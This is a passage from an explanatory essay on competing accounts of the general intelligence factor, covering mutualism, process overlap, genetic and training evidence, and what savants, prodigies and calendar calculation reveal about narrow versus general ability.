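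The most direct test so far comes from Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*. They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning with visual patterns, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They then modelled each person's gain on one test as

gain in reasoning = β × first reasoning score + γ × first vocabulary score

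with a matching equation for vocabulary. The coupling, γ, measures whether people who start with a larger vocabulary gain more in reasoning than others with the same reasoning score. If *g* alone drives development, there should be no such direct links. Raymond Cattell's investment theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, implies a link from reasoning to vocabulary only.

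Kievit and colleagues found that vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning (standardised coupling 0.20) and reasoning predicted gains in vocabulary (0.14). These effects are small, equivalent to about 4% and 2% of the differences in gains between people. The mutualism model still fitted the data much better than the other two, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Its lead over the *g* model shrank considerably, but did not disappear, when the researchers let age affect the individual test scores as well as *g*.

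The study used only two tests, so it compared mutualism with a narrowly measured *g*. Measurement error may also have produced some of the coupling. If someone with a large vocabulary has an unlucky day on the reasoning test, their vocabulary score will help predict a better reasoning score next time, even if neither ability has grown. And because the study didn't manipulate vocabulary, the link could run through the environment. Kievit and colleagues suggest, for example, that people with large vocabularies may end up in more demanding classes, which then improve their reasoning. They think *g* and mutualism most likely operate together.

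The evidence on how *g* changes with age is more damaging. If abilities begin independent and become linked as they grow, the general factor should strengthen through childhood. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gilles Gignac examined test results from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that increase came from differences in the number of subtests given at different ages. Bardach and colleagues also found no general trend with age in the loadings on *g* they estimated for schoolchildren.

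Supporters can reply that *g* forms earlier, perhaps before the age of the youngest children Gignac studied. Van der Maas and colleagues show that raising the support between the 16 abilities in their model from 0.05 to 0.065 makes the general factor reach full strength before the abilities have grown much. But by their formula, the correlations in adults would then be far too high.

| Support between each pair of abilities | Adult correlation, 2 abilities | Adult correlation, 16 abilities |
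|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Human test scores correlate far less strongly than 0.99. With 16 abilities that support each other equally, the model produces correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 only if the level of support is between about 0.046 and 0.053. Above about 0.067, the abilities would grow without limit, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". The model doesn't explain why human development would settle in such a narrow range. This is a weakness of the simplest version, and versions with unequal support or random disturbances may be less sensitive to the exact level of support.

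### Shared attention and control

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, builds on Thomson's theory but is more specific about what tests have in common that makes them correlate. Some mental processes, such as rotating a shape in the mind, serve only one kind of content. Others are executive processes, which keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions, and people need these for verbal, numerical and spatial problems. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain, all tests draw on the shared pool of general processes, so they all correlate. Tests of the same ability also share specific processes, so they cluster into group factors.

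A general factor can emerge even if no single executive process appears in every test. A verbal test might share one process with a numerical test, which shares another with a spatial test. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019), by Schmank, Goring and colleagues including Kovacs and Conway, concludes that *g* is a consequence of correlated performance and that there is no such thing as general cognitive ability.

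Process overlap theory also differs from Thomson's in how processes combine. Thomson's elements add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another, whereas in process overlap theory a weak executive process can limit the whole performance. Suppose a puzzle has an executive step and a spatial step, and a solver must get both right. For people with a 90% chance of getting the executive step right, raising the chance on the spatial step from 60% to 90% raises the chance of solving the puzzle from 54% to 81%. For people with a 50% chance on the executive step, the same spatial improvement raises the chance of solving it from 30% to 45%.

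Spatial talent therefore makes less difference to people with weak executive processes, so their scores on different tests should be more alike. This would explain why *g* might be stronger at the low end of ability, as Spearman suggested. However, in most of Bardach and colleagues' estimates, specific strengths helped children with low *g* more than those with high *g*.

Troche and colleagues tested the theory's central claim with data from 228 adults aged 18 to 30, who had taken 18 short tests of reasoning, speed and memory. To measure sustained attention, participants watched a stream of letters and responded only to an italic X. To measure selective attention, they reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Another task measured how fast they made simple decisions. If the correlations between mental tests come from several separate executive processes, the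 two kinds of attention should account for different parts of them. Instead, both kinds of attention and decision speed explained only what the correlations had in common, as one would expect if a single general influence affected all of them. Troche and colleagues caution that other executive processes might still behave as the theory predicts. Even so, a theory that explains *g* as the result of separate processes needs evidence that those processes have different effects, and this study didn't find any.

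### What do genes add?

Genetic data can help test whether there is one underlying capacity, though they may not settle the question. In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) used DNA and scores on seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. They calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the same genetic variants influence two traits.

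The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the test scores themselves. A genetic version of *g* accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in the seven tests, while ordinary *g* accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores. This genetic *g* accounted for 95% of the genetic variance in a test where people connect numbers and letters in alternating order, but 9% in simple reaction time.

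That last figure is evidence against the idea that *g* is basic mental speed, since the purest speed measure in the set shared the least with the others. Brain size is also a poor candidate for a single cause, because its genetic correlation with genetic *g* was 0.20, far too low for the two to be the same thing.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found 30 regions of the genome associated with genetic *g*. In a separate check, they identified 24 regions whose effects on the tests did not follow the pattern expected if they acted through *g*. One of these contained a variant of the *APOE* gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Three of the 24 were also among the 30, so those three probably influence particular abilities.

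These results show that many genetic influences on mental ability are broad, but not that the influences pass through one capacity, as de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge. In Thomson's theory, a variant that affects one element would affect every test that uses that element. In mutualism, a variant that raises the limit on one ability would also raise the others, because the benefit spreads as the child grows.

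Mutualism explains why the heritability of intelligence rises during childhood, if genes mainly set the limits of abilities, which matter more as abilities approach them. It has more difficulty explaining why tests with higher *g* loadings tend to be more heritable. To reproduce that finding, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic parts of different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. These correlations are far too weak to produce *g* by themselves, but assuming them means accepting that something general exists from the start.

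### Does training one ability improve the others?

Training studies come closer to testing causes, because researchers change one ability and observe what happens to the rest. Psychologists call it near transfer when training improves performance on similar tasks, and far transfer when it improves performance on quite different ones.

Meta-analyses have found little far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones trained. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working memory training. People who had trained did better on other working memory tests straight afterwards. But compared with groups that had done another activity, they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Studies that found larger gains in working memory did not find larger gains in these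 other abilities.

Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues reached a similar result in 2019 by combining several meta-analyses, which also covered video games, music and chess. The average far transfer was zero after they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The failure of working memory training to improve other abilities is evidence against the view that *g* is simply working memory capacity. If that view were right, people whose working memory improved should have improved at everything. The failure is compatible with *g* being a fixed property of the brain, since training could teach a particular skill and leave *g* unchanged. But it doesn't favour that theory over others that predict the same failure.

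The results are also a problem for Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory. If working memory tests and reasoning tests share executive processes, strengthening those processes should help with both. The theory could still be right if practice mostly teaches tricks for the trained task, such as grouping digits, and barely changes the processes. Thomson's theory needs a similar defence, because it otherwise predicts that training will transfer in proportion to the elements two tasks share.

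Mutualism is in a better position because it implies much less transfer than the correlations suggest. In the simulation with 16 abilities and support of 0.05, the abilities correlate at 0.51. But if training permanently raises the limit on one ability, so that the ability ends up one standard deviation higher, each of the others eventually rises by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. A permanent gain of a third of a standard deviation, respectable for a training programme, would therefore raise each of the others by about 0.06 standard deviations, too little for most studies to detect. If training raises the ability for a while without changing its limit, all the abilities eventually return to where they were. These small effects also make mutualism hard to refute with short training studies. A better test would train children for years and follow all their abilities as they grow.

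### One table, four explanations

The four accounts describe the mind differently, but any of them can produce the same pattern of test scores. The table shows what would have to be true under each account for tests to correlate at about 0.5.

| Account | What would produce a correlation of about 0.5 | What *g* would be |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity | Every test has a loading of 0.71 on the capacity | The capacity itself |
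| Sampling | Every test uses a random half of the elements | A summary of how good a person's elements are overall |
| Mutualism | Each of 16 abilities supports the others with a strength of 0.05 | A weighted sum of the limits on a person's abilities |
| Process overlap | Tests share enough of their executive processes | An index of those processes |

According to the 2017 paper by van der Maas and colleagues, a mutualism model in which all abilities support each other equally implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. The abstract of *Measuring mental capacity* describes Spearman's theory and a modern version of Thomson's as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different pictures of the brain. Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores from process overlap theory without including a general ability, and a model with a general factor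 fitted the scores.

The consistency of *g* across test batteries is also weaker evidence for a single capacity than it first appears. If each battery contains many tests and each test draws on many elements, every battery will cover most of the elements, so the general factors will agree closely even under Thomson's theory.

Even a large *g* that researchers find repeatedly can't show that one general mechanism exists. Some versions of the accounts do predict different correlations. For example, a mutualism model in which the abilities support each other in a circle doesn't match any factor model. But the better evidence comes from watching abilities change, and it doesn't yet settle which account is right. Mutualism has the most direct support, from Kievit and colleagues, but the effects are small and *g* appears earlier in life than the simplest version of mutualism implies. A single general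 capacity is the simplest explanation, but nobody has identified it after more than a century.

Van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the accounts may each be partly right. In their combined model, abilities support each other, tests draw on several abilities at once, and some abilities, such as working memory, have more influence than others. A central ability like this could correlate almost perfectly with *g* without being its only cause.

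If one capacity produces *g*, enlarging that capacity in any learning system should improve all its skills. Thomson's theory and process overlap theory imply that changing one part would improve only the skills that use it, so skills would go together to the extent that they share parts. If mutualism is right, skills can start out unrelated and will come to go together only where learning one makes it easier to learn another.

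## What can savants do, and do they contradict the general factor?

The positive manifold is a pattern across many people, and savants fit it worse than almost anyone. Some psychologists take them as evidence that there is no general ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such uneven profiles occur and how well researchers have measured each person's other abilities.

### A short list of skills

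An examiner asked Thomas Fuller (1710–1790), an enslaved African known for rapid calculation, how many seconds a man aged 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours had lived. Fuller answered 2,210,500,800 within 90 seconds. When the examiner told him he was wrong, Fuller pointed out that the examiner had left out 17 leap years. Bennett (2012) recounts the case in *An Investigation into the Clinical and Cognitive Correlates of Savant Skills* and says that Fuller understood little besides numbers.

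Most later cases fall into a few areas, including calculation. According to Marsa, Rex Lewis-Clack, a blind American pianist with an intellectual disability, once played all 21 of Chopin's nocturnes although he had previously studied or played only six. The British artist Stephen Wiltshire draws city panoramas from memory, to scale and in great detail.

Treffert and Rebedew (2015) compiled a registry of 319 savants from letters, emails, media reports and personal contacts. The table shows the main skill of 281 people in it whose abilities appeared in childhood. It also shows the skills of 45 savants whom Saloviita and colleagues (2000) found by surveying Finnish institutions with 31,300 residents. The Finnish column adds up to more than 100% because some of those savants had more than one skill.

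| Skill | Registry, main skill | Finnish institutions, any skill |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 25% | 7% |
| Memory | 20% | 29% |
| Art | 19% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 11% | 2% |
| Mechanical or spatial skill | 8% | 4% |
| Calendar calculation | 5% | 62% |

The two lists contain nearly the same skills in very different proportions. Journalists and people who write to a website about savants probably notice pianists and painters more than people who can name the weekday of any date. Treffert and Rebedew also counted only each person's main skill, and many savants in the registry could calculate calendar dates as well.

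The registry's remaining entries include languages, sport, computing and, in 1% of cases, extrasensory perception, which some parents reported but Treffert and Rebedew do not claim to have confirmed. Neither list includes skill at persuasion, planning or managing an organisation. The range of skills can be narrow even within a domain. All 13 musical savants in a 1989 review by the psychologist Leon Miller played the piano.

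Good memory seems to accompany most of these skills. The abstract of *The savant syndrome* (2009) describes savant skill as "always linked to massive memory". Experimental results are more mixed. Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin, who ran many of the early experiments on savants, compared eight savant artists with people of the same IQ. The savants were no better at recognising shapes they had seen, but they were better at drawing them from memory. In a later experiment, gifted artists without disabilities drew a remembered scene more accurately than eight savants did, though the savants' drawings had as much artistic merit.

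### High for the person, or high for anyone

Treffert (2013), in *Savant Syndrome*, ranks savant skills in three levels, on a scale he admits is subjective. Splinter skills stand out only beside the person's other abilities, "talented" skills are in the middle, and prodigious skills are rare. He describes talented savants as standing out even compared with people without disabilities, whereas Young (1995), in *Savant syndrome*, uses "talented" for skills that would not be exceptional in other people.

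While recruiting participants, Young also found that many people described as savants did not meet the standard for either of the two higher levels. The researchers Bernard Rimland and Deborah Fein had rejected 30 proposed cases because the skill was too weak, but they did not explain how they decided.

Famous cases need checking too. Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist, is usually said to have played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto at 14 after hearing it once on television. In early versions of the story, he had never touched a piano before. According to Young, later interviews with his family established that he had already been playing folk songs and that there had been a piano in the house since he was eight. His memory for music may still have been extraordinary, but nobody had measured his ability before that evening.

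In tests, musical savants have reproduced and remembered music about as well as musicians with ordinary intelligence, though judges often found their playing mechanical. That is very good for someone with an IQ of 60, but trained people can do the same, so it gives little support to the idea that narrowness by itself takes a skill beyond what a generalist can achieve. Calendar calculation looks more superhuman, but few people without disabilities try to learn it.

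Many people, including very able ones, have abilities that are high only compared with their own other abilities, and this doesn't make them savants. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome* (Boschi, Planche and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 60 children with an average IQ of 135. In 87% of them, the highest and lowest of the four index scores were more than 23 points apart, and the average gap was 35.6 points. If the four scores correlated at 0.5, the average gap in the general population would be about 22 points. Much of the extra gap came from the children's speed scores, which averaged 113, while their verbal scores averaged 141.

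### How many autistic people have such a skill?

The most quoted estimate, that one in ten autistic children has a special ability, comes from Rimland's 1978 survey. Parents of 5,400 children received the questionnaire, and 531 reported such an ability. Later estimates are mostly higher. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) is the largest recent study, and *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) gives the highest estimate.

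| Study | Autistic people | What counted as a skill | Share with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland (1978) | 5,400 | Any special ability that parents reported by post | 9.8% |
| Bölte and Poustka (2004) | 254 | A current skill above the person's own level and the norm for their age, from a parent interview | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues (2009) | 137 | A skill reported by parents, or a peak on one part of an IQ test | 28.5% |
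| Bennett and Heaton (2012) | 125 | A skill that parents considered outstanding for the child's level | 42% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 | Same as Bölte and Poustka, but at any time in the person's life | 62.6% |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 | A current skill in one of five areas, excluding memory | 25.9% |

Two of the studies happen to have 254 participants each and used versions of the same interview, yet one found nearly five times as many people with a skill as the other. Meilleur and colleagues suggest that counting past skills explains part of the difference, since a child who reads very early may no longer stand out at 15. But in their study only about 5% had lost all their skills, so counting only current skills would still leave well over half of the sample with one. Their participants also had a higher average IQ (87 against 73), and clinicians in the two studies may have judged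 the parents' answers differently.

Estimates of how common savant skills are depend heavily on whether memory is counted. Daniel and Menashe left it out, but it was the most common skill in Meilleur and colleagues' sample, found in 52.5% of participants. Visual-spatial skill followed (32%), then reading (22%), and drawing, music and calculation (about 17% each). Estimates also depend on age. Parents reported a skill in 28% of Meilleur's two- to five-year-olds and in 78% of those aged 14 or over.

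The 28.5% that Howlin and colleagues report is 39 of 137 people. Only 93 of the 137 had a parent's report and only 87 had taken the IQ subtests, so people with just one measure could qualify only on that one. Marsa divides the same 39 people by 93 and gets roughly 40%. The two measures mostly picked out different people. Of the 39, 24 had a skill their parents described, 23 had a peak on the IQ subtests, and only eight had both.

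Studies also differ on how often people with one savant skill have at least one more. The figure was 72% in Meilleur and colleagues' sample, 45% in the registry and 21% in Howlin's sample. It is likely to be higher when parents can count skills from any period of the person's life and when the standard for each skill is lower.

All but one of these estimates come entirely from parents, who know their own child well but may not know how well other children of the same age can draw or calculate. The figures are therefore better evidence that autistic people often have uneven abilities than that a third or two-thirds of them are savants like Lewis-Clack.

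### Does general ability still matter?

Most of the evidence suggests that savant skills are more common at higher IQs, which would not be the case if they were independent of general ability. In Daniel and Menashe's sample, children with a skill had an average IQ of 95.8, compared with 75.9 for the others. In Meilleur and colleagues' sample, the averages were about 90 and 80, and the odds of having a skill rose by nearly half with each additional 15 points of IQ. In Howlin's study, nobody with a nonverbal IQ below 50 had a skill that their parents rated as outstanding. However, Bölte and Poustka found no IQ difference between savants and non-savants.

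Some savants may score below the floor of 50. Bennett cites a review of 58 studies in which savants' IQs ranged from 33 to 114, and Treffert reports that some reach 125 or higher. Scores at both ends of the range may also be unreliable. Young describes a savant, tested by Hermelin and O'Connor, who had an IQ of 70 on one test and 128 on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test of visual patterns on which FC did so well.

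Meilleur and colleagues' second study, of 40 autistic people aged 14 and over who had completed perceptual tasks, gave the opposite result. Here a "peak" meant scoring at least one standard deviation above one's own IQ at telling tones apart or copying patterns with blocks. People with a peak had an average IQ of about 89, compared with about 104 for those without one. The reversal comes largely from the definition, because a person with a low IQ needs a lower score to have a peak. When the skill also has to be good by other people's standards, a low IQ makes it less likely.

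### What the general factor allows

The one-factor model of test scores does not rule out savants, and it gives an estimate of how rare they should be. Suppose that a skill correlates at 0.5 with general ability, that both follow the bell curve, and that someone is two standard deviations below average in general ability, which is an IQ of 70. The expected level of the skill is

0.5 × (−2) = −1

or one standard deviation below average. People with that IQ differ from one another in the skill, with a standard deviation of

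√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

A person two standard deviations above the population average is three above the expected level of −1, which is 3 / 0.87 ≈ 3.46 of these smaller deviations. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000. If the skill and general ability were independent, the chance would be about 2 in 100, roughly 85 times higher.

The table gives the same chance for other IQs and for a skill that correlates at only 0.3 with general ability.

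| IQ | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.3 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.3 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 228 in 10,000 |
| 70 | 3 in 10,000 | 32 in 10,000 | 228 in 10,000 |
| 85 | 19 in 10,000 | 80 in 10,000 | 228 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 105 in 10,000 | 180 in 10,000 | 228 in 10,000 |

Savants should therefore be rare, become rarer as IQ falls, and appear mostly in skills that correlate weakly with general ability. Because each person has several skills, reaching that level in at least one is likelier than reaching it in a particular one. If six skills each correlated at 0.5 with general ability, about 16 in 10,000 people with an IQ of 70 would reach that level in at least one.

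Surveys of institutions for people with intellectual disabilities give rates of this size. In 1977 A. L. Hill asked the heads of 300 American institutions how many savants they had. The 111 who replied were responsible for about 90,000 residents and reported 54 savants, or 6 in 10,000. The Finnish survey found 14 in 10,000. The match is only rough, because many residents have IQs well below 70, some are autistic, and the staff who answered had no fixed standard for what counted as a savant skill. But these rates give no reason to think that the general factor breaks down among people with intellectual disabilities as a whole.

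A few savants also have little effect on the correlations from which psychologists calculate *g*. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 in a population, replacing one person in every thousand with someone two standard deviations below average on the first ability and three above on the second lowers the correlation only to 0.49. A general factor can therefore be real and large even though some people's abilities don't fit it at all.

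### Where the simple model fails

The autism figures look much too high for this model, though some of the excess comes from lenient standards for what counts as a skill. If a skill counts when it is just one standard deviation above the population average, and six skills each correlate at 0.5 with general ability, about 26% of people with an IQ of 87 would have at least one. That was the average IQ in Meilleur and colleagues' first study. So a prevalence of a quarter, or even somewhat more, doesn't by itself show that autistic abilities are less connected than other people's.

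Test scores are a better check because the standard is explicit. Howlin and colleagues counted an IQ subtest score as a peak if it was at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above the person's own average. If subtests correlate at between 0.4 and 0.5, the one-factor model predicts that about 2 to 4% of people will have a peak on at least one of eleven subtests. Group factors would raise that a little. In Howlin's sample, 26.4% of people had such a peak.

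Meilleur and colleagues' second study also had a comparison group of 38 typically developing people with similar scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices. Of the autistic participants, 57.5% had a peak on at least one of the two tasks, against 13.2% of the comparison group. With a correlation of 0.5 between each task and IQ, the model predicts peaks in about 6% of the comparison group on each task, close to the actual 6% for block patterns and 9% for tones. It predicts about 27% on each task for the autistic group because their IQs were lower, assuming they were no better at the tasks than the comparison group. The actual figures were 38% for block patterns and 47% for tones.

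Lower IQ scores thus account for part of the gap, and better perception, especially of pitch, accounts for the rest. A model with one set of loadings for everybody doesn't capture this, and it describes most people quite well but a sizeable minority badly.

The IQ scores themselves may be misleading. Laurent Mottron, one of Meilleur's co-authors, told Marsa that the "islands of genius" disappear when researchers measure autistic people's intelligence with more suitable tests, because their other abilities turn out to be higher than they seemed. In the second study, the autistic group averaged about 94 on the Wechsler test, which relies heavily on language, but the equivalent of about 110 on Raven's. Their perceptual scores no longer stood out when compared with their Raven's scores.

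If this argument is right, many savants have good general ability and poor language. But Raven's is a single test of visual patterns, and autistic people may be unusually good at that kind of task. If so, Raven's measures another of their strengths, and the Wechsler average is a better estimate of their general ability. Neither score is a safe baseline for someone whose abilities vary as much as FC's. It is safer to say that autistic people's scores vary more from test to test than other people's do, and not to put an exact figure on how far a skill exceeds a person's "general level".

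### Separate intelligences?

The psychologist Howard Gardner drew a stronger conclusion from savants. His 1983 theory of multiple intelligences holds that people have several relatively independent intelligences, such as musical, spatial and linguistic, each with its own support in the brain. If musical intelligence can develop alone, we would expect to find some people with great musical ability and little else. Young reports that Gardner and his supporters attribute the positive manifold to test-taking skill, since someone who stays calm and follows instructions will do better on every test. Treffert takes a similar view of savants, arguing that IQ tests measure only one kind of intelligence and that savants have others.

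Nettelbeck and Young (1996), in *Intelligence and savant syndrome*, reply that savant skills are "not intelligent". In their account, a savant has a sound but narrowly focused long-term memory and an aptitude for one kind of material. In an earlier thesis, Young studied 51 savants and found their skills rule-based, rigid and highly structured. Calendar calculators, for example, kept to their usual strategies even when a different one would have been easier. On this view, Gardner overstates what savants show and ignores the evidence for a general factor.

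The claim about rigidity is weaker for music. In 1987 Hermelin, O'Connor and Lee found that five musical savants, whose average IQ was 59, did better on tests of musical invention than six children with two years of musical training. When Lemke and a professional musician improvised on the same pieces, the researchers found both highly inventive. Treffert wrote in 1988 that savants were not very creative, but says he changed his mind after watching them progress over many years from copying to improvising to composing. The 1987 experiment is a poor test of talent because the savants may have had much more keyboard experience than the children, but it shows that a low IQ need not prevent musical invention.

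It is also too convenient to call these skills unintelligent. If a skill counts as intelligent only when it shows the flexibility that goes with general ability, no savant could ever be evidence against general ability. A better reply to Gardner is that his theory has to explain why abilities correlate in nearly everybody, and savants are too rare to explain that. Test-taking skill is a weak explanation for the correlations, since pitch discrimination already correlated with performance in school subjects in Spearman's data.

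Savant skills are also too narrow to support Gardner's theory of separate intelligences. Most calendar calculators can do very little ordinary arithmetic, so their skill is only a fragment of what he means by mathematical intelligence. If such a fragment can develop alone, the mind has many more separable parts than the intelligences on his list.

O'Connor and Hermelin accepted that there is a general ability, but thought that savant skills depend on mental functions outside it. General ability might still influence how a savant develops the skill. In 1992 the psychologist Michael Anderson proposed a fuller theory of this type. In his theory, a general processor does a person's deliberate thinking, and differences in its speed between people produce *g*. Separate modules do particular jobs, such as seeing depth in a scene, automatically and without using the processor. Someone with a slow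 processor can therefore have modules that work perfectly well.

Anderson's theory explains how one person can have low general ability and an intact specific ability. It explains less well why the specific ability would be outstanding, since his modules work about equally well in everyone. He also allows for special aptitudes in verbal and spatial thinking, but these work through the general processor, so a slow processor should hide them. The theory also has trouble explaining calendar calculation, since people are unlikely to have inherited a module for it.

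Nettelbeck and Young conclude that Anderson's theory and Douglas Detterman's each explain some features of savants but not others. Detterman describes the mind as a system of separate processes, some of them central enough to affect almost everything a person does. Nettelbeck and Young suggest combining the two theories by replacing Anderson's single processor with a system of processes, while also allowing for specific aptitudes. They think Philip Vernon's older hierarchical model, with *g* at the top and narrower abilities below it, fails because it has no room for high skill independent of general intelligence.

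That last criticism applies to the view that *g* is a necessary ingredient of every skill. As a statistical description, a hierarchy is compatible with savants, because every score in it has a part that *g* doesn't explain, and in a few people that part will be very large. Savants do refute the belief that nobody can be very good at anything mental without being fairly good at most things.

### Child prodigies

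Child prodigies, who match skilled adults in a demanding field while still very young, can look like savants without the disability. If special talents were wholly separate from general abilities, prodigies should be ordinary outside their field. Joanne Ruthsatz tested eight prominent prodigies in a 2012 study. Marsa reports that they scored at least two standard deviations above average in working memory, and that six of the eight were at the 99.9th percentile.

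Working memory is one of the abilities most closely connected with *g*, so this is evidence that exceptional early skill draws on a broad ability. But the sample was only eight children, whom Ruthsatz found through the internet, press coverage and referrals. Prodigies also practise a great deal, and memorising long pieces of music may improve a child's scores on memory tests, although the training studies suggest that such gains rarely carry over to very different tasks.

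Bennett found something similar in savants. She compared 17 autistic children who had outstanding skills with autistic children of the same age and IQ who had none. The savants were better at finding patterns and at several other tasks, but concentration and working memory were the strongest predictors of which group a child belonged to. Because the groups had the same overall IQ, higher intelligence alone can't explain the difference. The chapter *Prodigies and Savants* in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* (2019) suggests that specific talent and general ability may both play a role.

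FC's scores only partly fit this. He was average at repeating numbers, which depends on short-term memory, but one of his two lowest subtest scores was in letter-number sequencing, which tests working memory.

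## How do narrow gifts arise?

Bennett's finding that savants concentrate better than other autistic children of the same IQ suggests that narrow gifts come from long practice. Other researchers think that savants process information in an unusual way and so notice patterns that most people miss. Allan Snyder of the University of Sydney holds that everyone has these skills but that healthy brains suppress them. Some versions of the argument from savants to specialist AI assume that a narrow gift requires a loss of other abilities, but these explanations differ on whether it does.

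### Why would anyone practise that much?

Memory athletes, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, show how far practice can take someone without a developmental condition. The best have trained for thousands of hours. Savants may develop their skills through practice too, but that would not explain why a child would spend so long on calendars or piano pieces.

Hughes and colleagues describe two theories. The psychologists Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital think that because many autistic people have difficulty working out what others think and feel, they may pay less attention to other people and have more time and mental capacity for a special interest. Julia Simner and colleagues think instead that savants reach extraordinary levels of skill through an obsessive urge to rehearse. Savants should have weaker social skills than other autistic people if Happé and Vital are right, and be more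 obsessive if Simner and colleagues are.

Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, doubts that practice matters much. He quotes people with long experience of savants, who report that the gifts appear unprompted between about ages five and eight and don't improve with practice. But practice is easy to miss. FC's parents knew he had been interested in calendars, dates and time since he was six, yet didn't know he could work out the weekday of a date until Bouvet and colleagues studied him.

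Kaufman suggests in Scientific American that savants learn their skills implicitly, by picking up patterns from many examples without instruction or awareness, much as children learn the grammar of their first language. He and his colleagues found that this kind of learning was intact in autistic people whose deliberate learning was impaired. A skill learned this way would seem to come from nowhere, even to the person who has it.

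### Details, rules and correspondences

Practice doesn't explain why savants so often choose calendars, music or realistic drawing. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen thinks the choice follows from how autistic people perceive the world. According to *Talent in autism* (2009), unusually sharp senses lead to excellent attention to detail, which in turn leads to a strong drive to find the rules of a system. He calls this drive systemising. The rules have the form "if *p*, then *q*", such as "if 1 March is a Sunday, then so is 8 March".

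Bouvet, Laurent Mottron and their colleagues object that savants also excel where rules are unreliable, as in English spelling and musical improvisation. In Mottron's theory, perception plays a larger and more independent part in autistic people's thinking than in other people's. This helps them notice when two structures match and use one to recall or manipulate the other, an ability Mottron calls veridical mapping.

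FC, for example, says he works out weekdays by "thinking with musical notes". The seven white piano keys from C to B stand for Monday to Sunday, and all twelve keys of an octave stand for the months. When Bouvet and colleagues showed him a weekday and played a note, he judged correctly in all 168 trials whether the two matched, taking a little over two seconds each time. They also describe GT, a nine-year-old autistic boy who estimated weights by comparing them with a 35-gram cereal bar. He said he did this for anything under 10 kilograms, and his accuracy differed above and below that weight.

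These are two people's reports of their own methods. FC might have learned the calendar some other way and added the notes later as a memory aid. A better test would be to teach savants a new rule-based skill. If either Baron-Cohen or Mottron is right, savants should learn it more accurately than other people.

### Working out a weekday

Calendar calculation is a useful test case because a person can do it almost entirely from memory or almost entirely by rule. Someone could remember that 18 September 1990 was a Tuesday, or work it out by rule.

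Someone could work out the weekday of any date in a century by memorising the weekday on which each month begins, which takes 1,200 facts instead of about 36,500. For 18 September 1990, the remembered fact, or anchor, is that 1 September was a Saturday. The 15th was therefore also a Saturday, and the 18th, three days later, was a Tuesday. Another method requires remembering even less. A year can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not have a leap day, so there are only 14 different calendars. Someone who knows all 14 needs only to remember which one each year used.

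A person who prefers rules can start from a single known date, such as 1 March 2013, which was a Friday.

1. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February has come in between. From 1 March 1990 to 1 March 2013 there are 23 years and six leap days, a shift of 29 weekdays. That is four full weeks and one day, so 1 March 1990 was a Thursday.
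2. March, April and May have 92 days between them, which is 13 weeks and one day. June, July and August also have 92. So 1 June 1990 was a Friday and 1 September was a Saturday.
3. Two weeks after 1 September is the 15th, also a Saturday, and three days later is Tuesday the 18th.

Calendar savants seem to use at least some of the calendar's regularities. Hughes and colleagues describe an experiment in which savants named the weekday of 1 November faster after a question about 1 March than after one about 1 September. In any given year, 1 March and 1 November fall on the same weekday. Someone who had stored every date separately would gain nothing from this link. Part of the gain could come from giving the same answer twice in a row, but Kaufman reports that savants' systematic errors also suggest that they use rules.

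However, savants don't seem to work through the rules one step at a time. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* reports that they can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can give the weekday of 31 July 1914. Anyone following the three steps above would have to try one year after another to make that list. FC found 16 of 20 answers to reversed questions, such as which months of 2007 had a Monday the fifth. Most likely, savants remember a large number of dates, which repeated exposure has organised around the calendar's regularities, so they can find a weekday from a date or a date from a weekday.

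People who are not savants can also have the skill. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* notes that the distinguished mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway had it, and suggests that it is rare among other people mainly because few are interested in it.

In 1990 the psychologist Dennis Norris showed that a small neural network could learn calendar calculation from examples, without being able to do arithmetic. A network trained on the whole task at once memorised its training dates but did badly on new ones. Norris got better results by dividing both the network and the training into three parts, for the days of one month, then the months of one year, then the years. The divided network gave the right weekday for most new dates, though leap years still caused errors.

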